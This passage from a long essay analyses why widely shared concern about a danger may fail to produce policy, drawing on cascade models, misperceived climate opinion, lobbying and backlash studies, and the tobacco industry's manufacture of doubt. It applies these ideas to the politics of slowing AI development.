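In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people have thresholds for joining a riot of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 people. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a pollster would find the two crowds almost identical.

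The failed cascade is just as easy to restart. If one outsider joins the instigator, the two people who need to see two others act will join too, and then so will everyone else.

Thomas Schelling developed similar ideas at about the same time. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists the applications he suggested, including applause, jaywalking, bank runs and political revolutions.

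The economist Timur Kuran explained why revolutions can take everyone by surprise. People who dislike a regime often praise it in public because dissent is dangerous, a habit he calls preference falsification. In 1991 he applied this idea to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Each citizen knew about her own discontent but saw mainly displays of loyalty from others. Once a few people protested openly, it became a little safer for the next group to join them. Something similar may happen among researchers who keep quiet about a danger because they expect their colleagues to laugh, although they risk only embarrassment.

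Cascade models later became popular explanations of the Arab Spring, a use that Slee (2012) criticises in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*. A serious difficulty is that nobody can measure thresholds in advance. If an uprising spreads, a modeller can say that the thresholds formed an unbroken sequence, and if it dies out, that the sequence had a gap. The models show that widespread private agreement can have no effect for years and then suddenly matter, but they are little help in predicting when.

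### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

When people hide their views or don't discuss them, most members of a group can misjudge what most of the others think. This is called pluralistic ignorance, and there is good evidence of it on climate change.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults to estimate how many Americans supported four climate policies and how many were at least somewhat worried about climate change. They compared the estimates with national polls from the same year, which described the policies in the same words.

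| | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Carbon tax, with other taxes cut by the same amount | 67% | 37% |
| Solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Fully renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Depending on the question, between 79 and 88 per cent of respondents underestimated support. Republicans gave lower estimates than Democrats, but both thought supporters were a minority. Education made almost no difference, since people with doctorates were off by 27 percentage points and people who never finished school by 28. Policymakers may be no better informed. Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research in which many congressional staff underestimated support for carbon limits in their own districts.

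The causes are less certain. People tend to assume that others agree with them, which would explain why conservatives gave lower estimates but not why liberals were wrong too. Viewers of conservative news were further off than otherwise similar people, and so were readers of small left-wing outlets. Those readers may have realised that their views were unusual among news audiences and wrongly concluded that they were unusual in the country as well. These are correlations, so they don't show that the news caused the errors.

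Some of the gap may arise because people tend to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, whatever the subject. This would pull estimates of a 66 per cent share towards the middle, but it probably could not push the average below 50.

The "actual" figures may also be too high, because people may exaggerate their concern to an interviewer. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* checked for this with list experiments in Germany and the United States. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the average counts shows what share of people agree with it. If surveys miss some sceptics, part of what looks like pluralistic ignorance is Kuran's preference falsification, and the public's guesses are closer to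 the truth than they appear.

*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap in the United States. In its sample, 79 per cent said that people should try to fight global warming, while the average estimate of that share was 61 per cent. Respondents recognised that most people held this view but underestimated how many did.

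The same economists then surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people thought that only 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would. The average estimate was too low in every country. People could say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, so the 69 per cent probably overstates how many would really pay. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* prompted the economists to discuss this problem. Still, in an American sample, people who said yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than people who said no.

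People who thought that more of their fellow citizens would pay were more willing to pay themselves. Each additional percentage point in a person's estimate went with a rise of 0.46 points in their own willingness. If the estimates caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would make about another 12 per cent of the world's population willing to pay. But the willingness may instead cause the estimates, since generous people may assume that others are generous too. Experiments are needed to separate the two effects.

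### Whether correcting the mistake changes behaviour

Andre and colleagues ran one such experiment with 6,000 Americans, who divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, with some of the choices carried out. The average donation rose by $12 among people told that 62 per cent of Americans try to fight global warming, and by $16, or about 6 per cent, among those told that 79 per cent think people should do so. Support for climate policies also rose. The effects were larger among people who doubted climate change. Believers in human-caused climate change normally gave $142 more than those who didn't believe in it, and telling people what other Americans do narrowed this difference by 27 per cent.

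*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects among 3,653 people in 11 countries. The researchers told some participants what share of the population actually believed that humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. This did not make believers more willing to change how they lived or more supportive of government action. It may have made them more willing to express their opinion to strangers, but the effect was tiny and could have been zero. A follow-up in Brazil suggests that participants had taken in the information, since being told the true figure raised estimates of that share by about 11 percentage points.

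Two differences between the studies help reconcile these findings. Geiger and colleagues examined the effect only on believers, whereas Andre and colleagues found their largest effects among doubters. The studies also gave people different information. Someone who learns that most people believe in a danger still doesn't know whether they will act, and the rule q > c/b depends on what they will do.

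In a third test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action, including correcting pluralistic ignorance, among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants could then do a tedious task that paid for real trees, and none of the 11 methods increased the number of trees. The correction did have a positive effect when the analysis adjusted for the time each method took, but this analysis was exploratory, so it offers only weak support.

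These experiments suggest that private corrections have small effects at best, but the experiments are not a very direct test of the theory of coordination. A donation or a tree does some good even if nobody else contributes, so participants had little reason to wait for others. The researchers also informed each person separately, so participants learned what other people thought but had no reason to think those people had learned it too. This is closer to the messenger than to the loudspeaker in the experiment by Thomas and colleagues. A public correction before a strike or a vote might do more, but that remains a prediction.

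There seems to be no comparable study of what people think others believe about AI. In a survey of 1,330 American adults described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI, with almost no difference between the parties. It is unclear whether Americans know that they agree. Sparkman and colleagues note that perceptions of public opinion are especially likely to lag when opinion has changed recently but policy hasn't, as may well be the case with AI. But they also link part of the error about climate change to conservative news and local politics, which may distort perceptions less on a question that does not yet divide the parties.

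## Why costly measures create organised opponents

Even a majority that knows it is a majority can lose to a small group with more at stake. The fourth link in the argument is that costly measures create opponents. Whether those opponents organise depends largely on who bears the costs and who benefits.

### Five firms against 300 million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who want the same policy have a collective action problem of their own, because anyone who doesn't help to campaign for it will benefit from it anyway. A small group can often overcome this because its members notice when someone doesn't contribute, and one member may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign. A large group usually stays unorganised unless it can offer something that only members get, such as cheap insurance.

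Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $10 billion each and save 300 million people $300 each. The public would gain $90 billion and the firms would lose $50 billion, for a net gain of $40 billion. Now suppose that $500 million of lobbying would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. Each firm's expected gain from the lobbying is $1 billion, so any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid for all of it. The public's expected loss is $9 billion, which is more than the firms' combined gain of $5 billion, but it comes to only $30 per person.

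The citizens could match the firms' campaign for $1.67 each. But if every dollar of lobbying shifts the odds equally, a firm earns $2 for each dollar it spends, while a citizen earns about six millionths of a cent. As in the town that needed a flood wall, stronger belief in the danger can't make up for having so little influence. Even reading about the rule for an hour isn't worth a citizen's time, so she may never hear of it.

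In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson built on Olson's logic by sorting policies according to whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, give an example of each combination:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics (antitrust) | Client politics (farm subsidies) |
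| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics (clean air) | Majoritarian politics (labour regulation) |

The invented safety rule is in the same category as clean-air laws. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody, such as a campaigning group or an ambitious politician, has to take up the cause of people who would not organise on their own. Many countries have clean-air laws, so such measures can pass, but they start at a disadvantage.

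### Free-riding or a fight over who loses

The games in the earlier sections treat each country as a single player who decides whether to contribute. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that this describes climate politics poorly. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for the free-rider account weak compared with its influence. They see climate politics mainly as a conflict between winners and losers, much of it inside countries.

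Colgan and colleagues develop a similar view into a theory about assets, by which they mean any source of material wealth, including a worker's skills. Some assets, such as oil fields and cattle farms, contribute to climate change and lose value if governments act against it. Others, such as fisheries and coastal houses, lose value if governments don't. They call politics "existential" when a group could completely lose something central to it. A miner can bargain over the size of a pay cut, but he has much less to bargain about if the mine closes and he can't easily retrain.

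This account explains some behaviour that free-riding does not. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions while it carries on as before, but Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Colgan and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to stop anyone from acting, since cuts anywhere would reduce the value of Saudi oil.

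Opponents of a costly measure may be defending more than their income. Power plants in Bełchatów, a Polish coal-mining town of about 60,000 people, generate a fifth of the country's electricity. The mine and the plants employ 8,000 people directly, and the rest of the town depends on them indirectly. Residents venerate Saint Barbara, the patron saint of miners, and the town's logo is an "on" button. A climate policy that closed the mine would end a way of life as well as wages, and a payment might not make up for that.

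The theory also predicts that people whose property is threatened by climate change will organise in favour of climate policy. There are some signs of this, such as a 2017 letter to the G20 governments in which institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets supported the Paris Agreement. But van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out that most threatened owners have not mobilised. Banks and insurers still facilitate investment in fossil fuels, ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, and people in highly exposed coastal states keep voting for parties that deny climate change. Olson's logic may explain why homeowners haven't organised, since there are millions of them, but it can't easily explain why the large insurers haven't. Perhaps people are less likely to organise against a loss that may come in thirty years than against one that a new law would impose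 next year.

In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) defend the free-rider school against Aklin and Mildenberger. The dispute is about two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger attribute to free-rider models: that countries match one another's policies, and that they do nothing without a formal agreement. A defender of the models can deny that the models imply either prediction.

In a hypothetical world of ten identical countries, each tonne of emissions prevented spares the world $200 of damage, or $20 per country. A government that cares only about its own citizens will make every cut that costs less than $20 a tonne, whatever the others do, but it will not make cuts that cost between $20 and $200, although the world would gain from them. This government acts without a treaty, yet it is free-riding on a large scale. Evidence that countries act alone is therefore not enough by itself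 to refute the free-rider account.

Later work by Aklin and Mildenberger also suggests that voters care what other countries do. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, which they wrote with Mark Buntaine, reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries. People's support for ambitious policy rose when another country's government pledged to act unconditionally, but not when its pledge depended on what others did.

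The two accounts are compatible, because a government may have a reason to leave the work to others and also face powerful opponents at home. But they call for different remedies. A treaty with inspections reassures a government that fears its rivals will cheat, but does little about opposition from the country's own coal towns.

### A climate bill, wind turbines and a car ban

The Waxman-Markey bill would have cut American emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but its supporters were a few votes short in the Senate and withdrew it the next year. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 per cent of all American lobbying spending at the time.

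*Political lobbying and climate policy* explains how Meng and his fellow economist Ashwin Rode estimated what this money achieved. They first had to work out which firms the bill would hurt, without relying on what the firms said. People were betting on whether the bill would pass, and the prices of these bets gave daily estimates of its chances. If a firm's shares tended to fall when those chances rose, investors evidently expected the bill to hurt the firm.

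Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain, although the two sides spent similar amounts. Meng and Rode calculate that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points (from 55 to 42 per cent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*). They estimate that this caused $60 billion in climate damage on average, or more than $80 for each dollar spent on lobbying.

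The 13 points come from a game-theoretic model of lobbying, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions. Other events also hurt the bill, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the majority they needed to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate. McMahon adds in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the data omit private firms and advocacy groups, although listed companies accounted for about 86 per cent of the spending.

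Olson's contrast between small and large groups does not fully explain the result either. Some of the biggest spenders, such as General Electric, stood to gain from the bill, so both sides included large firms with a lot at stake. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) reports Meng and Rode as saying that the firms that stood to lose may have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues. Their data could not show which of these explanations was correct.

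Voters can also punish a government for a measure. Stokes (2016) studied this in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* using a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances sort people into groups almost as a researcher would. In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed a law that encouraged companies to build wind turbines and took away local communities' power to refuse them. Developers chose the windiest sites they could get, so which communities got turbines depended largely on wind speed and little on political loyalty.

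Stokes compared voting before and after the law in 6,186 precincts, the small areas in which votes are counted. By the 2011 election, 184 of these had a proposed turbine and 52 had a working one. The Liberals' share of the vote fell by 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposal than in similar ones without, and by about 8 to 10 points more in those with a working turbine. The effect disappeared beyond about 3 kilometres from the turbines. A separate estimate that used wind speed to predict where developers would propose turbines gave a fall of about 8 points.

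These voters mostly blamed the government responsible for the policy. The federal Liberal Party, which had no control over it, lost little or nothing in the same places. Most of the provincial party's losses seem to have come from people who changed their vote, though turnout also rose by about two percentage points where developers had proposed turbines.

In a representative poll a year before the election, 90 per cent of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. But more than 50 local groups campaigned against the turbines, and Stokes estimates that the turbines lost the Liberals about 6,050 votes across the province. The Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, and the government then placed an effective moratorium on new turbines. If those votes were decisive, a very small minority of voters overturned a policy that most Ontarians supported.

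The study can't show exactly what angered people. Some may have accepted the turbines but resented having no say. If so, a law that left communities a choice might have provoked less opposition. Backlash isn't inevitable. In the United States, Democratic candidates appear to have gained votes where developers built wind turbines.

Milan's administration, led by the centre-left Democratic Party, announced a ban on polluting cars in 2018 and introduced it in two stages in 2019, according to Bocconi University's *Distribution costs will make or break green transition*. Lega, a right-wing populist party, attacked the ban as a fashionable left-wing project that penalised ordinary people. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024) found that owners of banned vehicles, who typically lost €3,750 because of the ban, were significantly more likely to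 vote for Lega in the elections that followed.

Owners who received compensation from the local government were no more likely to switch to Lega. This suggests that compensation can prevent a backlash, but the evidence comes from only one city, and compensated owners may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their votes. Meng and Rode likewise conclude from their model that giving free emission permits to the firms that opposed the Waxman-Markey bill could have improved its chances.

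In the invented example, the public could pay the firms $50 billion to cover their losses from the safety rule, and each citizen would still gain about $133. In practice, though, firms have reason to exaggerate their losses. Colgan and colleagues also note that polluters may refuse a deal today if they expect a better one later. A government that promises payments over twenty years may also lose office after four, with most of the payments still due.

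### How a disliked remedy can weaken belief in the danger

Opponents can campaign to spread doubt about a danger. But a costly remedy might also weaken belief in the danger without any campaign, if people who dislike the remedy become less willing to accept that the problem exists. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this effect "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper.

In one experiment, Americans read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, together with a proposed response to climate change. Only 22 per cent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise as much as the statement claimed when the response was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, but 55 per cent did when it relied on the free market. The proposed response made no difference to what Democrats believed. Another experiment suggested that people on the left can react in the same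 way. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

Dislike of a measure's price could turn a supporter into an opponent by lowering her estimate of the danger. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she will lose €10,000, and a measure that would cost her €2,000 would certainly prevent the loss. She should support it, since it saves her €2,500 on average. If dislike of the price lowers her estimate to 15 per cent, the measure seems to save her only €1,500, and she will oppose it. If someone asks her afterwards, she will say that she doubts the danger, although she changed her mind because of the price.

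The gap between 22 and 55 per cent is a weak guide to how much a real law would change people's beliefs, because striking first results in psychology often shrink when other researchers repeat the work with larger samples. The result also has a more charitable explanation. A reader who distrusts regulation may suspect that anyone who recommends it has exaggerated the problem. She would then be judging the source, perhaps reasonably, rather than denying a fact because she dislikes its consequences.

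Evidence from real policies suggests that people can oppose a remedy without changing their view of the problem. Colantone and colleagues conclude that Milan's drivers objected to the uneven burden but did not turn against environmentalism in general. In Ontario, many people near the turbines believed that the turbines damaged health, which peer-reviewed research did not support. People could hold this false belief about the remedy while fully accepting that climate change was dangerous.

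The cost of a measure can therefore plausibly weaken belief in a danger through solution aversion, but the strength of this effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. If it is strong, people who first hear about a danger alongside a single, very expensive remedy may be especially hard to convince that the danger is real. Offering several remedies would then help, as long as at least one of the cheaper ones works.

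### Who would lose from a slowdown in AI

A successful slowdown in AI would benefit everyone alive and people not yet born, mostly by lowering the risk of catastrophe, but much of the cost would fall on a few companies and their investors. Clean air rules divide benefits and costs in a similar way, though the stakes are lower on both sides.

The leading AI developers now have revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year, and the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres and other equipment. Suppose a slowdown would delay a developer's next model by a year and cost it $10 billion in profit. Cutting the chance of the slowdown by ten percentage points would then be worth $1 billion to that company, more than all the lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill appears to have cost. Some investors in AI already spend money on elections.

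The design of the measure affects who would fight it. Suppose an investor has put $50 billion into chips that will be obsolete in five years. If a slowdown left them idle, he would lose about $10 billion a year. If it only stopped companies from training more powerful models, he could still use the chips to run existing ones and would lose much less. A permanent ban on advanced AI might destroy a company that makes nothing else, but one that also sells advertising or software would survive. On Colgan and colleagues' theory, the specialised company should fight harder.

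But that company's owners and staff also have to live with the danger. As with the ten laboratories, a company that thinks the harm is large enough may support a limit that binds its rivals too. It may also support rules to gain an advantage over competitors. Colgan and colleagues observe that polluting firms sometimes endorse green policies that hurt their competitors more than themselves.

Delay probably strengthens the opposition, because each new data centre adds to the wealth that a later slowdown would threaten. In Colgan and colleagues' theory, owners of more valuable assets have more political power, both because they can spend more on lobbying and because governments are reluctant to damage an important industry. The points of no return that Cappelen and colleagues describe would also make users more reluctant to accept a slowdown.

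Many of the people who could lose from an AI slowdown are not rich. A small shop may rely on AI to answer customers in languages that its owner doesn't speak, and a blind man may use it to read his post. Most of these users would lose too little to organise, but companies could campaign in their name. Workers who build and maintain data centres could lose their jobs. If they live and vote in the same few towns, they could influence elections as the opponents of Ontario's wind turbines did. Other workers would gain, particularly those whose jobs AI threatens, so a slowdown could have organised supporters too.

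Patients may have the strongest objection. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and slowing AI development by a year would delay a cure by a year. The slowdown would then cause 100,000 more deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the slowdown would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 80,000.

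Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk by one in a thousand will readily support it. Anyone who expects developers abroad to carry on regardless will think the delay would cause 100,000 deaths for no benefit. A patient with two years to live may oppose the delay even if she thinks it would work, because she could die before the cure arrives.

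## How interested parties manufacture doubt about a risk

A company that stands to lose from a costly measure can lobby against it, as the opponents of the Waxman-Markey bill did, and can also attack the belief that makes people want it. The fifth link in the argument is that opponents have a motive to attack that belief. The cigarette industry's files show in unusual detail how some of them did so.

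### The tobacco strategy

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated magazine, published the article "Cancer by the Carton". Within a year, doctors had caused tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, and newspapers across America had reported the result. The heads of six tobacco companies sought help from the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to counter the scientific evidence with research of their own.

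The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed what followed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), using documents that came out in lawsuits. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws on their account. The strategy had five main parts.

1. Fund research. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. The industry later supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was sound, and it was useful to cigarette makers because it gave them something else to blame.
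2. Select results. The companies paid for studies and published the ones that suited them.
3. Promote dissenters. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers. It emphasised favourable research, much of it by independent scientists, and questioned the rest.
4. Demand more proof. In a 1972 memo on SourceWatch, a public relations specialist at the industry's lobby group described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The industry meanwhile called for more research as the only way to settle the question. Since there is always more research to do, this could go on indefinitely.
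5. Press for equal coverage. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the industry used this rule to get its side on the air.

According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute*, the sugar industry had founded a similar research body in 1943, before the cigarette makers did, and the tobacco committee later hired that body's first scientific director.

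In a 1969 proposal, staff at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* also quotes an accompanying paper, which aimed to free millions of people from the "false conviction" that smoking causes cancer. The marketing staff may have believed that the conviction was false, but a 1963 memo by the company's chief lawyer, described in PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, indicates that senior executives already knew about the dangers.

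In 2006, in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had falsely denied and minimised the harm from smoking for decades, even though their internal documents recognised it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that she found the smallest company, Liggett, not liable. She also found that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. An outsider could therefore have honestly doubted the harm in 1954, and for the next ten years the lack of consensus helped hide the companies' dishonesty.

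The campaign's effect is harder to judge, because tobacco rules might have come slowly even without it. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was part of the culture, including among doctors and legislators, and that the industry gave money to politicians.

### What Exxon forecast and what it told the public

The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, left records of global warming forecasts precise enough to check for accuracy. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the forecasts that its scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 per cent proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with independent forecasts at the time and the warming that followed.

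Supran and Oreskes had compared the company's private and public statements in a 2017 paper. About 80 per cent of its internal documents and peer-reviewed papers that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 per cent of its editorial-style advertisements in the *New York Times* did so, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. Some of its scientists published their work in journals, so it did not keep the science secret, and an accurate forecast by a company's scientists doesn't prove that its directors believed it. But the gap between 80 and 12 per cent is hard to explain as an honest difference of opinion, because only the general public, who read the advertisements rather than the journals, got the version that cast doubt on the science.

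Companies can also pay others to express doubt. In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), the sociologist Justin Farrell used computers to analyse 40,785 texts that 164 organisations opposed to climate action had produced between 1993 and 2013. Organisations funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations were more likely than the others to have produced polarising texts, and they wrote about different themes. This correlation doesn't show whether the donors changed what the organisations wrote or chose organisations that already wrote what they liked. Either way, their money helped those views reach more people.

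### How true evidence can mislead

Interested parties can manufacture doubt about a risk without saying anything false. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to show how a company can mislead policy-makers by sharing only accurate results.

Suppose an old treatment works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one works for 60 per cent, but nobody knows yet that the new one is better. An honest trial can make the new treatment look worse by chance. If each trial gives it to ten patients, about 17 trials in 100 will have fewer than five successes. If each gives it to 100 patients, only about 2 in 100 will have fewer than fifty.

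Suppose 100 teams each run a ten-patient trial of a new treatment, and the company that sells the old one publicises only the 17 trials that went badly. The new treatment worked for about 600 of the 1,000 patients, but for only about 61 of the 170 (36 per cent) in the publicised trials. All the company's figures are true, and none of the researchers did anything wrong.

The policy-makers in the model also hear from some scientists directly, so the outcome depends on which side sends them more evidence. A minister might think the new treatment works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. One success then cancels one failure, so she can subtract the failures from the successes. An average ten-patient trial counts for +2, while the average trial the company picks counts for about −2.8.

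If 20 teams each run a trial every month, the company will find about three in which the new treatment looks worse and send her those, which together count for about −9.4. To outweigh them, she needs to follow at least five of the teams herself. If she follows only three, they contribute +6, and she will become increasingly confident that the new treatment is worse, even as the scientists become certain that it is better.

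Adding scientists can make this worse, because if the number of teams doubles but the minister still follows only five, the company has twice as many misleading trials to choose from. Larger trials leave it with almost no misleading evidence. With 100 patients in each trial, a single team contributes about +20 a month, while the misleading results from all 20 teams come to less than −2. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders fund a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing.

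A company that runs its own trials has the opposite incentive. If it can afford to treat 1,000 patients, its best strategy is to run 1,000 trials with one patient each and publish only the 400 or so failures, so that the treatment appears never to work. A single trial of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the new treatment. But in a large field, sharing other people's results often misleads policy-makers more, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

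Journalists can slow the spread of accurate beliefs without meaning to. Suppose a reporter tries to be fair by covering one favourable and one unfavourable trial each month. Her readers will still move towards the truth, because the favourable results are stronger on average (about +3.9 against −2.8). But they will learn only about a quarter as fast as from two randomly chosen trials.

The model probably overstates the danger in one respect, because its policy-makers never suspect that anyone has filtered the evidence. A minister who knew that the company sent only bad trials could ignore them, or ask how many it had left out. She would find this harder if the company worked through scientists who seemed independent.

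In *Manufacturing Doubt* (2018), the economists Yann Bramoullé and Caroline Orset ask how much an industry should spend on creating doubt as scientists become more certain of a danger. In their model, citizens give the industry's claims as much weight as independent science, and the government does what citizens think best. The industry spends more as the evidence against it grows, then abruptly stops when the evidence becomes strong enough.

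Suppose, as a simplified example, that a government will ban a product if the public thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to be harmful. The product is worth $100 million to its maker, which must spend $2.5 million to lower the public's estimate by one percentage point. If scientists put the chance of harm at 40 per cent, the company doesn't need to spend anything. At 60 per cent it spends $25 million, and at 80 per cent it spends $75 million. At 95 per cent it would have to spend $112.5 million, more than the product is worth, so it gives up. On this account, companies campaign hardest when the evidence is strong but not overwhelming. A lack of campaigning may mean only that regulation seems unlikely.

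### Baum's forecast for AI

In 2018 Seth Baum asked whether companies might use the tobacco strategy to defend superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject, from politicised scepticism, which serves some other purpose. An engineer who argues at a conference that superintelligence is impossible may be an intellectual sceptic. If her employer quotes her in an advertisement meant to stop a law, it is using her doubt politically, although her own motive has not changed.

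Baum found little politicised scepticism at the time. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he heads, summarised his paper in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, which reports only hints of such scepticism at technology companies. It adds that some AI researchers appeared to profess doubt to protect their field's reputation and funding. Exaggerated promises about AI had led to funding cuts before, so they had reason to fear more hype. But Baum wrote in the institute's *October Newsletter* that there was potential for much more politicised scepticism, especially if regulation became a serious prospect.

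He also expected politicised doubt about superintelligence to be unusually effective. Many of the people who understand AI best work for companies that would lose from restrictions. He compared this to leaving the study of smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent system would be catastrophic, so the uncertainty could last. Some of the same companies also run the search engines and social networks through which people learn about the subject.

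Regulation has since become a serious prospect, and part of the forecast has come true. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to shape regulation for its own benefit. Technology companies have also used the older method to defend other products. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that there was too little evidence to blame the companies' products for addiction.

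On catastrophic AI risk, however, the AI industry has not behaved like the tobacco industry. Opponents of regulation within it have put money into elections, but there seems to be no AI counterpart to the tobacco committee, which had its own grants and pamphlets. The heads of several leading AI companies say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas cigarette makers denied the danger for decades. Some of the best-known warnings come from the industry's own experts, which goes partly against Baum's prediction. He did foresee that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

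Nobody can yet fully test the forecast, because Baum's definition depends on motives. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) reports that the tobacco industry's secret documents first leaked in 1994 and that millions more were released from 1998 under a legal settlement with 46 states. The first leak came four decades after the industry founded its research committee. If an AI company is now running a similar campaign, proof may not appear for a long time, so the lack of proof today is little evidence either way.

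### The charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies

Some critics argue that AI companies manipulate debate about risk by exaggerating it. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, contrasts them with tobacco companies, which asked for more evidence of present harm. He thinks AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes so that existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small. In his view, they can then claim that only they can control what they have built.

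He bases this mainly on the companies' behaviour. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

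Tobacco companies set a precedent for using voluntary rules in this way. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document that showed the companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments were ineffective. The companies promoted the agreements anyway, partly to prevent binding laws.

O'Sullivan makes a broader version of the charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that warnings of extinction turn questions about labour and corporate power into abstract puzzles, make AI companies look like humanity's reluctant guardians, and help justify enormous investments. In his view, donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good through careful calculation, helped spread these ideas to universities and governments.

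It is reasonable to suspect this of companies that profit from seeming powerful, but there are good replies. O'Sullivan's own history traces the idea to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, who had no AI products to sell. Some prominent people who now warn about AI have given up money to do so, or at least gained no obvious profit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

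The broken moratorium is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Like some of the ten laboratories in the earlier example, a developer can sincerely want a binding ban and still keep building until there is one. So if an executive signed the letter and kept building, that alone doesn't show whether he was sincere.

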